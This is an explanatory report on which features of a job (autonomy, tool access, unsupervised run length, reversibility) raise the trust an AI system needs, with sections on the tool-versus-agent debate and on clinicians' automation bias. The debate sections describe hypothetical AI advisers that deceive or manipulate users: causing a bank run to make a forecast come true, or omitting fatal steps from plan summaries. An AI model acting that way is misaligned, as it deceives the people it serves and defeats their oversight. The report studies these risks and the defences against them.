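# How autonomy, access and running time raise the trust an AI's job demands

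## What it means for a job to demand trust

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do work that ranges from drafting a letter, which a person then edits, to operating computers for days with nobody watching. For some of this work, a system whose aims and judgement are only roughly right is good enough. An editor can fix a skewed draft in a few minutes, while the same skew in a system that controls a bank account could do much more harm. Much research on AI safety is about how to give a system good aims and how to tell whether it has them. A related question is how good those aims need to be for a particular job, and which features of the job determine this.

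The question is most pressing for AI agents. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no standard definition of the term, even among leading developers. OpenAI describes agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", whereas Anthropic's definition requires a language model to direct its own process and tool use. The simplest distinction for this report is that agents, unlike earlier generative AI, can act and directly affect the systems they connect to. It comes from *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries.

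### Alignment, capability and trust

Alignment is the degree to which a system pursues what its principals want. Its principals are the people or organisations it acts for. Economists have long studied the human version of this issue, known as the principal-agent problem. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes it as a situation in which someone hands a task to a delegate with different motivations, who may then withhold information or put their own interests first. An AI system often has more than one principal, and following its developer's wishes faithfully may lead it to refuse an instruction from its user.

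Trust demanded is a property of a job. It is how confident one must be in a system's aims and judgement before it is acceptable to give the system that job. Trust earned is the confidence in a particular system that the evidence about it supports. Capability is different from both, since a skilled accountant can still embezzle. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) separates a system's capabilities, or what it can do under ideal conditions, from its propensities, or what it tends to do in real use.

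A rough calculation shows how a change in the job can raise the trust it demands, even if the AI system stays the same. Suppose a company saves $1,000 a month by having an AI prepare its payments to suppliers. If a clerk checks the output, a system with the wrong priorities might cost $250 in rework. Delegation then breaks even when the company is 20% confident that the system's aims are sound, since 0.2 × 1,000 equals 0.8 × 250. If the system sends the money itself and a bad month costs $99,000, the break-even confidence rises to 99%. Real decisions are harder, because nobody knows the probabilities this precisely and some losses would put the company out of business.

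Tomašev and colleagues use the term "trust calibration" for matching the trust placed in a delegate to its true capabilities. Matching trust to a system's aims is harder, and the evidence tends to be scarcer for jobs that demand more trust. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that an agent's reliability becomes more difficult to evaluate as the agent gains autonomy and access to outside tools.

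A company that doesn't trust an AI enough for a job can sometimes change the job. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) distinguishes alignment from control. A perfectly aligned system remains controllable, but sufficient safeguards might also keep an unaligned one under control. Whether any safeguards would be enough for a highly capable system is disputed.

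### Mistakes of skill and value errors

Suppose the company's AI pays an invoice twice. It may have misread a scan, which is a mistake of skill. Or it may have noticed the duplicate and paid it anyway, because its training rewarded clearing invoices quickly and it now values speed over its employer's money. This is a value error, a difference between a system's goals or priorities and what its principals want.

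*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) makes nearly the same distinction. It defines a mistake as harm a system causes without realising it, and misalignment as harm it knowingly causes against the developer's intent. "Knowingly" is used broadly here and includes a bias that the model has learned as a kind of instinct. An agent running a power grid makes a mistake, for example, if it overloads a transmission line and burns it out because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. The paper separates the two because they need different remedies. Testing, greater capability and automatic checks on each action all reduce mistakes. For misalignment, the paper recommends an approach from computer security, which is to treat the AI as an untrusted insider, restrict its access and monitor what it does, since a capable system with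 wrong aims may give answers that stand up to human scrutiny.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) sorts failures statistically, using the formula error = bias² + variance. Bias is a steady pull towards one wrong answer, and variance is scatter among several. The paper likens failures dominated by bias to misalignment and those dominated by variance to industrial accidents. However, this distinction only loosely matches the one between failures of skill and failures of values. A system that always misreads one supplier's invoice layout shows pure bias, even though nothing is wrong with its aims.

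Both sorts of error count towards the trust a job demands. Even if alignment were solved, AI systems could still have what Stix and colleagues call pure malfunctions. For example, when GPT-2 and GPT-3 models were asked about one very rare string of characters, they explained the word "distribute" instead. An auditor often can't tell the cause of an error from outside, but can usually establish that the system took an out-of-scope action, meaning one the operator or user hadn't authorised, whatever the system's intent.

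### What raises the demand

Five features of a job largely determine how much trust it demands. The first is the system's affordances, meaning anything in its surroundings that it can act on or through, such as a tool, an account, a network connection or a motor. Access to an email server, for example, lets a system use whatever skill it has at writing to strangers. Stix and colleagues distinguish affordances from permissions, which are authorisations to use them. A system may be able to reach and read a social media site but lack permission to post. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) observe in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* that, because tools matter this much, one underlying model can have hugely different profiles in different settings.

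Autonomy is how far a system decides and acts without a person's involvement. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from the agent's capability and the environment it works in, so a very capable agent that must consult its user before every action has little autonomy. The paper defines five levels of autonomy by the role left to the user.

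| User's role | Division of work | In paying suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user plans and directs; the agent helps on request | A clerk asks the agent to find one invoice |
| Collaborator | Both plan and carry out tasks; the user can take over at any time | The clerk handles disputed bills while the agent matches the rest |
| Consultant | The agent plans and acts, and asks for preferences and direction | The agent asks whom to pay first when cash is short |
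| Approver | The agent involves the user only when it is stuck or needs a sign-off | The agent prepares the payments and waits for consent |
| Observer | The agent does everything; the user can read logs or switch it off | The clerk watches the money leave |

Making the user an approver may be less safe than it looks. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists as open problems that inattentive users may approve requests without reading them, and that an agent told to seek approval for consequential actions may not recognise them. The paper also proposes that outside bodies issue developers autonomy certificates based on its scale of autonomy levels.

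How long a system runs without review separately affects how much trust its job demands. An unsupervised run is the time, or the number of steps, between one human review and the next. Two agents may both leave their users in the approver's role, but one may stop for review every ten minutes and the other every ten days. During the ten-day run, small errors have more chance to build on one another before anyone sees them. Analysts of such runs use "hazard" to mean the chance that an event, such as an out-of-scope effect, happens at a given step if the run has not already ended. Run length differs from the time horizon, a capability measure from the evaluation organisation METR. The time horizon records how long people take to do tasks that a model completes at a stated success rate, and a model may take minutes to do a task that would take a person a day.

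A company can also run many instances (running copies) of one model at once. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figure of about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering work there at any one time in August 2026. Automated monitors flagged roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people reviewed about 50 of them. Management theorists have long used the term "span of control" for the limit on how many workers one manager can effectively manage. Tomašev and colleagues treat the equivalent limit for AI agents as not yet established, and expect it to vary with the task.

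The last driver is reversibility, meaning whether anyone can undo an action's effects and how hard that would be. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, point out that this depends on the action and the practical difficulty of rolling it back, not on who authorised it. A clerk's review may stop a transfer to a fraudster, but if the clerk approves the transfer, the money is no easier to recover.

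Whether an action is reversible can depend on who receives it. Tomašev and colleagues class sending an external email as irreversible, along with executing a trade and deleting a database. Safin and Balta describe a public office whose agent sorts incoming documents and emails each one to the responsible unit. They class those emails as reversible, partly because the person who receives a misdirected document can catch the error. Designers can also make actions reversible. In what Safin and Balta call write staging, the agent writes to a provisional record, and the official record doesn't change until a separate step commits the update.

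These five features can vary independently. Feng and colleagues imagine an agent that runs all day without supervision but has no tool except a calculator, so it has great autonomy and almost no reach. Safin and Balta describe the opposite case, a "supertool" that can alter official records or send formal notices, but only when a person triggers each step. A company may sensibly give an agent wide access and still require approval for everything it does.

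In practice, designers can't choose an agent's autonomy and reach independently. As autonomy rises, people have fewer chances to correct errors, so Safin and Balta argue that an agent stays reliable only if its reach shrinks to what the model can handle alone. They draw this trade-off as a set of curves, which they offer as a qualitative sketch rather than a formal relationship. The direction is plausible, but the steepness of the trade-off still needs to be measured.

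### Three kinds of job

Paying a company's suppliers can be any of three quite different jobs, depending on how the company sets it up.

In an advisory job, the AI only supplies information or proposals, and a person decides and acts. For example, an AI reads the month's invoices and drafts a payment list. A clerk checks the list against the purchase orders, strikes out what looks wrong and makes the transfers. The AI has no access to the bank, and each run ends when it delivers the list. The clerk must therefore catch any mistakes before making the transfers, because the clerk can't undo a transfer afterwards.

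In a bounded digital job, the system acts directly, but only inside a limited computer environment whose changes people can mostly check and undo. For example, a company gives an agent a copy of its ledger and has it match payments to invoices and correct entries overnight. The agent may make thousands of changes with no one present. In the morning, an accountant compares the copy with the original and deletes the copy if the result is poor. The agent has high autonomy and runs for fairly long, but the job demands only modest trust because the agent cannot reach the bank or the real books. That boundary has to be maintained. If someone later sets the corrected copy to overwrite the original automatically, the same agent will be doing a job that demands more trust.

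An open-world job is one in which the system acts on people, money, networks or physical things in situations its designers did not list. The company now gives an agent its bank credentials and has it run purchasing for a quarter. The agent chooses suppliers, negotiates prices, places orders and pays. In the second month, a supplier writes with new bank details. In the third, a shortage forces the agent to choose between buying from a more expensive source and delivering late to an important customer. No instruction covers either event, so the outcome depends on what the agent considers and how well it judges. Safin and Balta place this kind of agent, one that carries out a whole procurement process and writes to official records at every step, in the region of their scheme with the highest barrier to practical deployment.

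Kasirzadeh and Gabriel draw a similar contrast between a financial adviser that can only recommend trades and one that executes transactions worth millions of dollars. They sort environments into simulated, mediated (where the system affects the outside world only through human intermediaries) and physical, then score an agent's likely impact from 0 to 5. Bank transfers fit awkwardly, since money that an agent sends by itself is neither simulated, mediated nor a tangible object. The definition of an open-world job therefore includes money and networks as well as physical things. A system with comprehensive influence over a mediated environment scores 4, the same as one with intermediate influence over a physical environment. By this scoring, an adviser whose every recommendation people follow does not belong at the bottom of the scale.

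### First jobs for very capable systems

Distinguishing jobs by the trust they demand matters most while developers cannot show that their most capable systems are aligned, because they are already giving those systems work. Pistillo and colleagues, of the safety organisation Apollo Research, report that AI agents write over 90% of the code that enters Anthropic's codebase, and that the share of the company's AI research and development led by agents rose from under 1% to 26% between February and August 2026. Standard alignment tests have failed to tell production models from models that researchers deliberately trained to be misaligned. Pistillo and colleagues fear that a company will unknowingly hand its research to a misaligned agent, which will then shape its successors. That is a forecast, but the pressure to remove human checks is easier to document. Anthropic says its Claude sessions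 spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input, so removing any human check speeds up the work. If some useful jobs demand much less trust than others, and developers can identify them, they could start with those jobs and gather evidence before moving on.

Philosophers and safety researchers have debated how much trust an AI's job demands, and theorists have built formal models. Experimenters have varied tools, tasks and running time in the laboratory, and companies have tried agents out in working businesses. Other evidence comes from the operating records of driverless cars and robots, data on how much freedom people grant AIs in practice, incident reports, and the limits that regulators and standards bodies have set.

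Real jobs seldom change one driver of trust at a time, so the drivers' effects are hard to separate. When a company moves an agent from drafting payment lists to a quarter of autonomous purchasing, the agent gains bank access, loses its approver, runs for months and starts taking actions that nobody can reverse. If the quarter goes badly, the accounts will show how much money was lost but not which of the four changes caused the loss.

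## Arguments over whether advice needs less trust than action

An AI that only advises leaves every decision to a person, so its job seems to demand less trust than that of an AI that acts. For more than a decade, philosophers and AI researchers have disputed whether this still holds when the adviser is more capable than the person it advises. They rely mostly on thought experiments, comparisons with existing software and a little mathematics. These methods can show how an adviser might do harm, but they can't establish how often that will happen.

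### Tool AI

The best-known case for keeping AI in an advisory role comes from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012) criticises the Singularity Institute, a research group that hoped to build a safe superintelligent agent, for neglecting the difference between a tool and an agent. Its main example is Google Maps, which scores several routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. The driver can follow that route, ignore it or change the settings.

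In Karnofsky's description, agents and tools both begin by calculating which action would maximise some parameter, given a fixed set of data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool tells the user what the action is, what it would probably lead to and which alternatives also score well. If programmers can separate the calculation from the execution, they can replace the instruction to execute the action with an instruction to display it. Karnofsky thought almost all software allowed this, and so expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-level ability across most kinds of thinking, to work as a tool by default.

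This claim is stronger than saying that people could contain a dangerous system by limiting it to output on a screen. Neither of the tool's steps involves maximising anything in the world, so on this view it has no goal that deceiving the user would serve. It could still misread a question and rank a bad option first, but that would be a mistake of skill, not the result of a wrong aim, because it would have no aims.

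Critics had told Karnofsky that a tool might do harm by gathering data, since that is a kind of action. The proposed answer was for the tool to recommend what data to collect and for people to review each recommendation. Reviewers could drop particular reviews once experience showed that those steps worked as intended, so the system would gain autonomy only as it earned trust.

### Specifying a safe adviser

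Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, answered a month later. *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) argues that "just make suggestions" is simple in English but hard to turn into a safe program. Even Google Maps doesn't examine every possible route, and on harder problems no planner could, so a planner's suggestions depend on how it searches as well as on what it is searching for. Yudkowsky gives the example of the Rubik's Cube, where anyone can see what a sequence of moves does, yet it took about 30 years to produce a program that solves every position in 20 moves or fewer. A planner that improved on human efforts of this kind would need to do original research and write its own code, which is much harder than scoring a list of routes.

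Yudkowsky identifies four abilities the proposed tool would need that nobody had explained how to build: understanding what the user wants, predicting the consequences of actions, finding good plans without trying them all, and explaining the result to a person. An agent needs at least three of these too, so much of the work of making an agent safe would also be necessary for a tool.

The part that explains plans creates a further problem, because its designers must decide what counts as a good explanation. If they reward the tool for giving users accurate expectations, it may favour outcomes that are easy to predict. If they reward it for good results, it may tell users something false that leads them to act well. If they reward it for making users happy, it gains by persuading them to take drugs. Still, Yudkowsky did not completely deny that a tool would be safer in a discussion from the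 same year, *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”*, and the disagreement is largely about how much safer it would be.

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguished between oracles, which answer questions; genies, which carry out a command and then wait for the next one; and sovereigns, which act indefinitely in pursuit of broad aims. At a company, an oracle would say which suppliers to pay, a genie would pay this month's bills when told to, and a sovereign would run purchasing. The three therefore differ in how long the system runs unsupervised, as well as in whether the system or a person acts.

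Bostrom thought people could confine an oracle fairly easily and check some of its answers with little effort, but he also had reservations, which the essayist Gwern lists in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). An oracle might manipulate users into asking easy questions, or change the world to make it more predictable. Even an oracle that worked perfectly would give its owners great power, which they could misuse.

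### How advice changes the world

An adviser with no motors, accounts or network connection can still have large effects if people do what it recommends. For example, Gwern points out that so many drivers follow Google Maps and Waze, a similar app that Google also owns, that the recommendations change the traffic. Sending each driver down the quickest route can leave everyone slower, and critics in Los Angeles and elsewhere say the apps do this. Drivers couldn't catch the error by checking their own routes, because each route may be the quickest for the driver who takes it.

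An adviser also influences people by choosing which options to show and how to describe them. Stuart Armstrong (2012), in *Tools versus agents*, imagines asking a superintelligent tool to prevent human suffering. Killing everyone would achieve this, but the user would see a series of emails to send, laboratories to fund and commands to type, and would depend on the tool's summary to learn where those steps led. Armstrong concludes that the ability to summarise is "nearly the entirety of the problem". Users can't train this ability by picking the summaries they prefer, since they don't know what the summaries leave out. They can practise on toy problems and make spot checks, but Armstrong considers these weak protection when a plan affects the whole human future.

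Armstrong also argues that a tool which ranks plans by their results will favour plans that people won't stop. A plan to kill a list of people one by one would rank badly because whoever was carrying it out would soon refuse to continue, while a plan that stayed attractive until it was too late to stop would rank well. In *Tools want to become agents* (2014), Armstrong adds that the AI itself is one of the user's most useful resources, so the best plan may be to give it more to do.

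Eric Drexler (2019), then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, suggests in *Reframing Superintelligence* that judging advice by the results it would have if the client accepted it would remove the incentive to manipulate. Suppose plan A would save a company $100,000 but has a 30% chance of acceptance, while plan B would save $60,000 and has a 90% chance. An adviser that maximises expected savings recommends B, which is worth $54,000 on average against $30,000 for A, and it can do better by exaggerating B's merits. An adviser that assumes acceptance recommends A and gains nothing by exaggerating, because the chance of acceptance is not part of its calculation.

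Drexler says that avoiding harmful plans still depends on how well the system generates and assesses options. Companies may also not want such a neutral adviser. Drexler expects that if they compete for users, appealing advice will beat helpful advice.

Forecasts can influence events because people believe them. Suppose an AI publishes the probability that a bank will fail this month, and its developer rewards it for accuracy. Left alone, the bank has a 2% chance of failing. If the AI publishes 2%, depositors stay calm and the forecast is correct. If it publishes 99%, they rush to withdraw their money, and that forecast is correct too. A common measure of accuracy, the Brier score, penalises the squared difference between forecast and outcome. The average penalty for a correct forecast of probability p is p(1 − p), which is 0.0196 at 2% and 0.0099 at 99%, so the AI scores better by causing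 a run on the bank.

As a possible remedy, a contributor to the 2012 discussion mentioned asking for a prediction of what would happen if a random event caused the answer to be thrown away. Armstrong developed this idea into the counterfactual oracle. After the oracle answers, a random device hides the answer from everyone on, say, one occasion in a hundred. An automatic system later scores each hidden answer against what happened. When people read the answer, the oracle gets a fixed score whatever it said. Its expected score is therefore 0.01 times its expected accuracy when nobody reads the answer, plus a constant. The oracle now scores best by forecasting 2% for the bank, and it gains nothing by frightening the depositors.

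The remedy has a drawback: the oracle predicts only what would happen if no one received its answer. That is useful for a warning, but not for predicting how well people will respond to the warning. The remedy may also fail if several instances cooperate. Another contributor to the discussion suggested that many copies could shape events to make one another's predictions more accurate.

Some advice is also too complex for its user to check. Yudkowsky gives the example of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, whose full reason for moving a pawn would be a tree of billions of possible continuations. A planner might recommend a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and nobody could confirm that it works by reading the sequence. A commenter on Karnofsky's original post, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, expected most of the benefits of advanced AI to come from big, complicated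 plans that people followed without really understanding them. Requiring users to understand every step would therefore give up much of the adviser's value.

### Bounded services and Scientist AI

Drexler thinks society could have very capable AI without building a general-purpose agent. His alternative, comprehensive AI services, is a collection of systems that each do a bounded task. A translation system, for instance, could draw on broad knowledge of the world and still only translate. Another task is developing new services, so the collection could eventually do anything an AGI could.

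Drexler sketches a system for engineering design in which one component talks to the client, another turns the client's wishes into technical specifications, and others generate, simulate and score designs. None has the task of improving itself or steering the world. People remain involved because finding out what the client wants is part of the job. Drexler concedes that no clear line separates safe services from unsafe agents, that services might together behave like an agent, and that people could use them to build agents with open-ended goals such as making money.

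In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose removing agency from the AI itself. One part of their "Scientist AI" would generate theories that explain the available data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Training would reward accurate explanation instead of success in the world. They argue that because the training objective has a single best solution, more computing power should make the system both safer and more accurate. To prevent self-fulfilling forecasts, they would ask about an imagined world in which the Scientist AI doesn't exist or has no influence, much as Armstrong's oracle does. The paper sets out a research plan, and in June 2025 Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, to pursue it.

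Bengio and colleagues hope that a Scientist AI would speed up research and help people build more advanced AI safely. They would also use it as a guardrail that estimates the chance that an agent's proposed action will cause harm and blocks the action if that chance is too high. An automatic guardrail does more than advise, because no person makes the final decision. If it wrongly passes a fraudulent payment, the money leaves the bank. The guardrail therefore needs much of the trust that the agent's job would otherwise demand.

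People could also turn a Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it how to reach a goal, carrying out its answer and telling it what happened. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this and call for technical, security and legal safeguards. A commenter on their summary objected that Scientist AIs and agents are less distinct than they suggest. For example, an AI that grades chess moves becomes a player once someone plays the move it grades highest. The commenter also suggested that several models of the world might fit the same data, so a superintelligent system could choose among them in ways that nobody could monitor.

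A reply in the same discussion makes a weaker claim, that training is more likely to produce a dangerous agent if it rewards outcomes in the world, measures them over long periods and gives the system frequent feedback. Rewarding a system for years according to a company's share price would be near the dangerous end, and rewarding it only for its written answers would be near the safer end. This claim is easier to defend because it treats agency as a matter of degree.

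### Whether advisers can compete

Even a safe adviser may lose out to rivals that act. Gwern's economic argument starts from Amdahl's law, under which the slowest part of a process limits the benefit of speeding up the rest. If a human overseer accounts for half the time a trading system takes to reach a decision, better software can at most double the system's speed. As the software gets faster, the person causes a larger share of the delay, so the gain from removing the person grows.

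People may also stop adding much to the quality of decisions. Gwern's example is "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of computers. At first, grandmasters chose most moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, people mainly chose among moves computers suggested. By about 2007, players were increasingly losing because of human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking the wrong square. Customers also usually want a result, such as reaching their destination, more than good advice about how to get it. For these reasons, Gwern expects companies and armies that use agents to outcompete those that use tools.

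The other argument is that acting makes a system better at learning and thinking. Some data are much more informative than others. Suppose a system must find the dose at which a drug becomes unsafe, to within a thousandth of the possible range. It would need roughly a thousand randomly chosen examples, but only ten if it can choose each test, because each test then halves the remaining range. Gwern applies the same reasoning to choosing how long to think, which settings to use and what experiments to run. Since an agent can always choose not to act, it should do at least as well as a tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting helps. DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, reached professional level by predicting human moves but became superhuman by playing against itself.

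Much of this activity takes place inside a computer. Picking its own training examples or playing Go against itself doesn't give a system access to a bank account, and its developer could still give it a purely advisory job. The learning argument is stronger for skills such as gripping objects with a robot arm, which are hard to learn without trying them. Overall, it gives developers a reason to let AIs make choices during training, but a much weaker reason to give them money or machines afterwards.

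Drexler accepts that speed will push people to hand tactical decisions to AI, such as launching defensive missiles or trading shares. But Drexler argues that quality matters more than speed in strategy, and that a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. Drexler adds that a leader short of time could scan the suggested options and make a quick gut choice. That leader would keep formal authority but probably wouldn't catch many bad options.

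Steven Byrnes doubts that competition is a good reason to give up on AI advisers. He argues in *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research* (2019) that a more powerful and less safe design will always be tempting, so society must agree on a limit at some point. He adds that a rule allowing AGIs only to put pixels on a screen would be simpler to verify than one limiting an agent's impact. One commenter replied that a company would insist its latest upgrade was still allowed, especially if a competitor stood to gain. Byrnes has since added a note that the post contains errors and doesn't reflect his current thinking.

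When companies compete, they lose more by waiting until a system has earned the trust a job requires, so they are more likely to give it the job too early. Competition doesn't reduce the trust the job requires.

### What a human check is worth

In his 2012 reply, Yudkowsky admitted he had made little progress in stating precisely what people gain when a human approves an AI's suggestion. The example of the company that pays suppliers gives a rough way to measure that gain. The table uses the earlier figures ($1,000 saved in a good month, $250 lost if the clerk catches a problem and $99,000 lost if the clerk misses it) and varies how often the clerk catches problems.

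| Share of bad months the clerk catches | Average cost of a bad month | Confidence needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $250 | 20% |
| 99% | $1,238 | 55% |
| 90% | $10,125 | 91% |
| 50% | $49,625 | 98% |
| 0% | $99,000 | 99% |

A perfect clerk greatly reduces the trust the job demands, but if the clerk misses one bad month in ten, the company still needs 91% confidence, not far below the 99% it would need with no clerk. Advice demands less trust than action only to the extent that the person would catch and reject bad advice, and if a single miss would do great harm, the person has to catch nearly all of it. If each miss does little harm, as in what researchers call low-stakes alignment, the company can instead correct the system after seeing poor results.

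The table also assumes that errors don't get harder to catch as the system improves. A capable adviser with the wrong aims could choose the errors most likely to get past the clerk, as Armstrong feared. Experiments are needed to measure how often people catch bad AI advice.

When an adviser is far more capable than its user, the trust it requires depends largely on whether checking an answer is easier than finding it. Anyone can test a solution to a Rubik's Cube by turning the faces, and a computer can check each step of a formal proof. A commenter on *Tools versus agents* proposed an AI that would receive only a set of axioms and a statement to prove, and would be reset after every problem. That job would require little trust however intelligent the system was. Nobody can test a business strategy or a public policy this way before acting on it. An adviser on these subjects could require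 almost as much trust as an agent with the same reach, although the user could still stop halfway through a plan that began to look wrong.

### The predictions and the agents of 2025 and 2026

Karnofsky was partly right about how AI would develop. The chatbots that became popular from 2022 were very general systems that mostly answered questions. But developers soon gave the same models tools to act with, and agents now write most of Anthropic's code. Because calculation can be separated from execution, it was easy to switch a system from answering to acting, or back. A system administrator who commented on Karnofsky's original post had described the same progression in 2012. The administrator would write a program that answered a question and, once it did so reliably, let it act with as little human input as possible. The results still surprised the administrator, even after long experience.

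The economic argument has held up best. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on a website accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that companies are making AIs more agentic because users want it and it makes business sense. Anthropic's figures show the pressure that Gwern described. Its Claude sessions would run about five times as fast if they never had to wait for people.

The evidence for the learning argument is mixed. Language models gained most of their general knowledge by predicting a fixed body of text, the passive kind of learning that Gwern expected to fall behind. Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, then made them much better agents. Gwern later noted that GPT-3 could already imitate agents after training only to predict text, so a system built as a tool may be closer to an agent than its designers intended.

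Yudkowsky's objections have also held up unevenly. Today's models understand most everyday requests, though no one has written the formal specification he asked for. But they don't offer users a list of options with transparent scores, as Google Maps does, and their developers can't fully explain how the models reach their answers. His more alarming prediction, that a superintelligent adviser would manipulate the people it served, remains largely untested.

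Drexler correctly predicted that AI research would be an important use of AI. But he expected a wide range of specialised tools, and companies now do much of this work with general-purpose models that act as agents. His prediction that senior people will keep strategic decisions for themselves is harder to judge, because most of the work Anthropic has delegated to AI so far is research and engineering.

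## Experiments on people who take AI advice or approve AI actions

In the payments example, the trust an adviser's job demands depends heavily on how often the clerk catches a bad month. Researchers have measured this kind of checking among doctors, members of the public and people supervising agents. The key measure is the acceptance rate for bad proposals, which is the share of an AI's wrong suggestions or unwanted actions that a person lets through. If 5% of an adviser's proposals are bad and its user accepts 40% of those, 2% of all its proposals become bad decisions.

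A low rate of accepting the AI's mistakes doesn't by itself show that someone checks well, since a user who rejects everything accepts no mistakes but gains nothing from the AI. Researchers also need to know what the person would have done alone. Studies of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it, therefore often count how many times people switch from a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the machine's advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), which examines the bias in pathology, traces this measure to a 2012 review.

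### Planted errors

The simplest way to measure automation bias is to plant errors in the advice. Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5% when the suggestion was wrong.

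*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, in which 44 doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Half could consult unaltered recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The other half could consult recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases. The group with unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and the group with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

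These averages probably understate the effect of a bad suggestion. If they cover all six cases, and the second group did no worse on the three with sound advice, its first-choice accuracy on the three with flawed advice was about 29 points lower. Consulting the advice was also optional, and about 70% of the doctors did so, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors.

Showing an AI's reasons may not stop its bad advice from misleading people. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark of AI second opinions, cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the loss. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) found that medical students gained most from AI when their own accuracy was weakest, but did not appear to reliably distinguish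 helpful from harmful influence.

The experiments also planted errors far more often than a good product would make them, in 30% of the later mammograms and half the cases in Pakistan. A doctor who sees one error a month might check less carefully than these volunteers did, and a short experiment can't measure that.

### Errors the AI makes by itself

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) left an AI's natural mistakes in place. Their system, CORA, searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports, then answers medical questions with citations. Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 questions unaided. They then saw CORA's answer and sources, judged whether the sources supported the answer, and could change their own. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% over 736 decisions.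 They changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones.

In 48 decisions, the doctor began with the right answer and CORA was wrong. Doctors accepted CORA's answer in 17 of these (35%), which made up most of the 23 spoiled answers. They were much more likely to abandon the right answer when they thought at least one cited source backed CORA's wrong one (15 of 23 cases) than when no source seemed to (2 of 25). The numbers are small, and the questions with convincing sources may simply have been harder.

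CORA alone was right 87.5% of the time, more often than the doctors were with its help. It was wrong in 92 decisions. In 44 of these the doctor also began wrong, and none of those ended right. The doctors finished with the right answer in only 31 of the 92, fewer than the 61 decisions in which they kept a wrong answer that CORA had correctly contradicted. Randomised trials have found similar results. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI advice improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but doctors working with the AI were not clearly better than the AI alone.

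Suppose the clerk who checks supplier payments misses bad proposals at the dermatologists' rate of 17 in 48. With the same costs as before, the average bad month costs 17/48 × 99,000 plus 31/48 × 250, or about $35,200. The clerk stops nearly two thirds of the bad payments, but the company still needs about 97% confidence in the system's aims to break even, compared with 99% without a clerk. If the clerk missed only 2 in 25, the rate for answers with no supporting source, the company would need 89%. These figures are only a rough guide because the miss rates come from questions about skin, not invoices.

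Some people are much better at checking AI advice. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) includes a crossover trial in which pathologists made diagnoses with and without AI. The AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and only 12 met a strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction. The pathologists could judge the same material themselves, which probably made the AI's errors easier to spot.

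### An adviser in working clinics

Most of these doctors had no patients waiting. The most extensive evidence from daily practice comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete a supervised internship. Since 2024, an AI tool called AI Consult has commented on the records Penda's clinicians write.

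Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues studied the tool's second version, which used GPT-4o, in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025). It runs in the background and shows a green tick, a yellow advisory or a red warning. The clinician must acknowledge a red warning but can overrule it. Penda randomly gave half its clinicians access, and the study covered 39,849 visits. Physicians who didn't know which clinicians had the tool rated 5,666 of the visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Penda's safety reports contained no case in which the tool's advice caused harm. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

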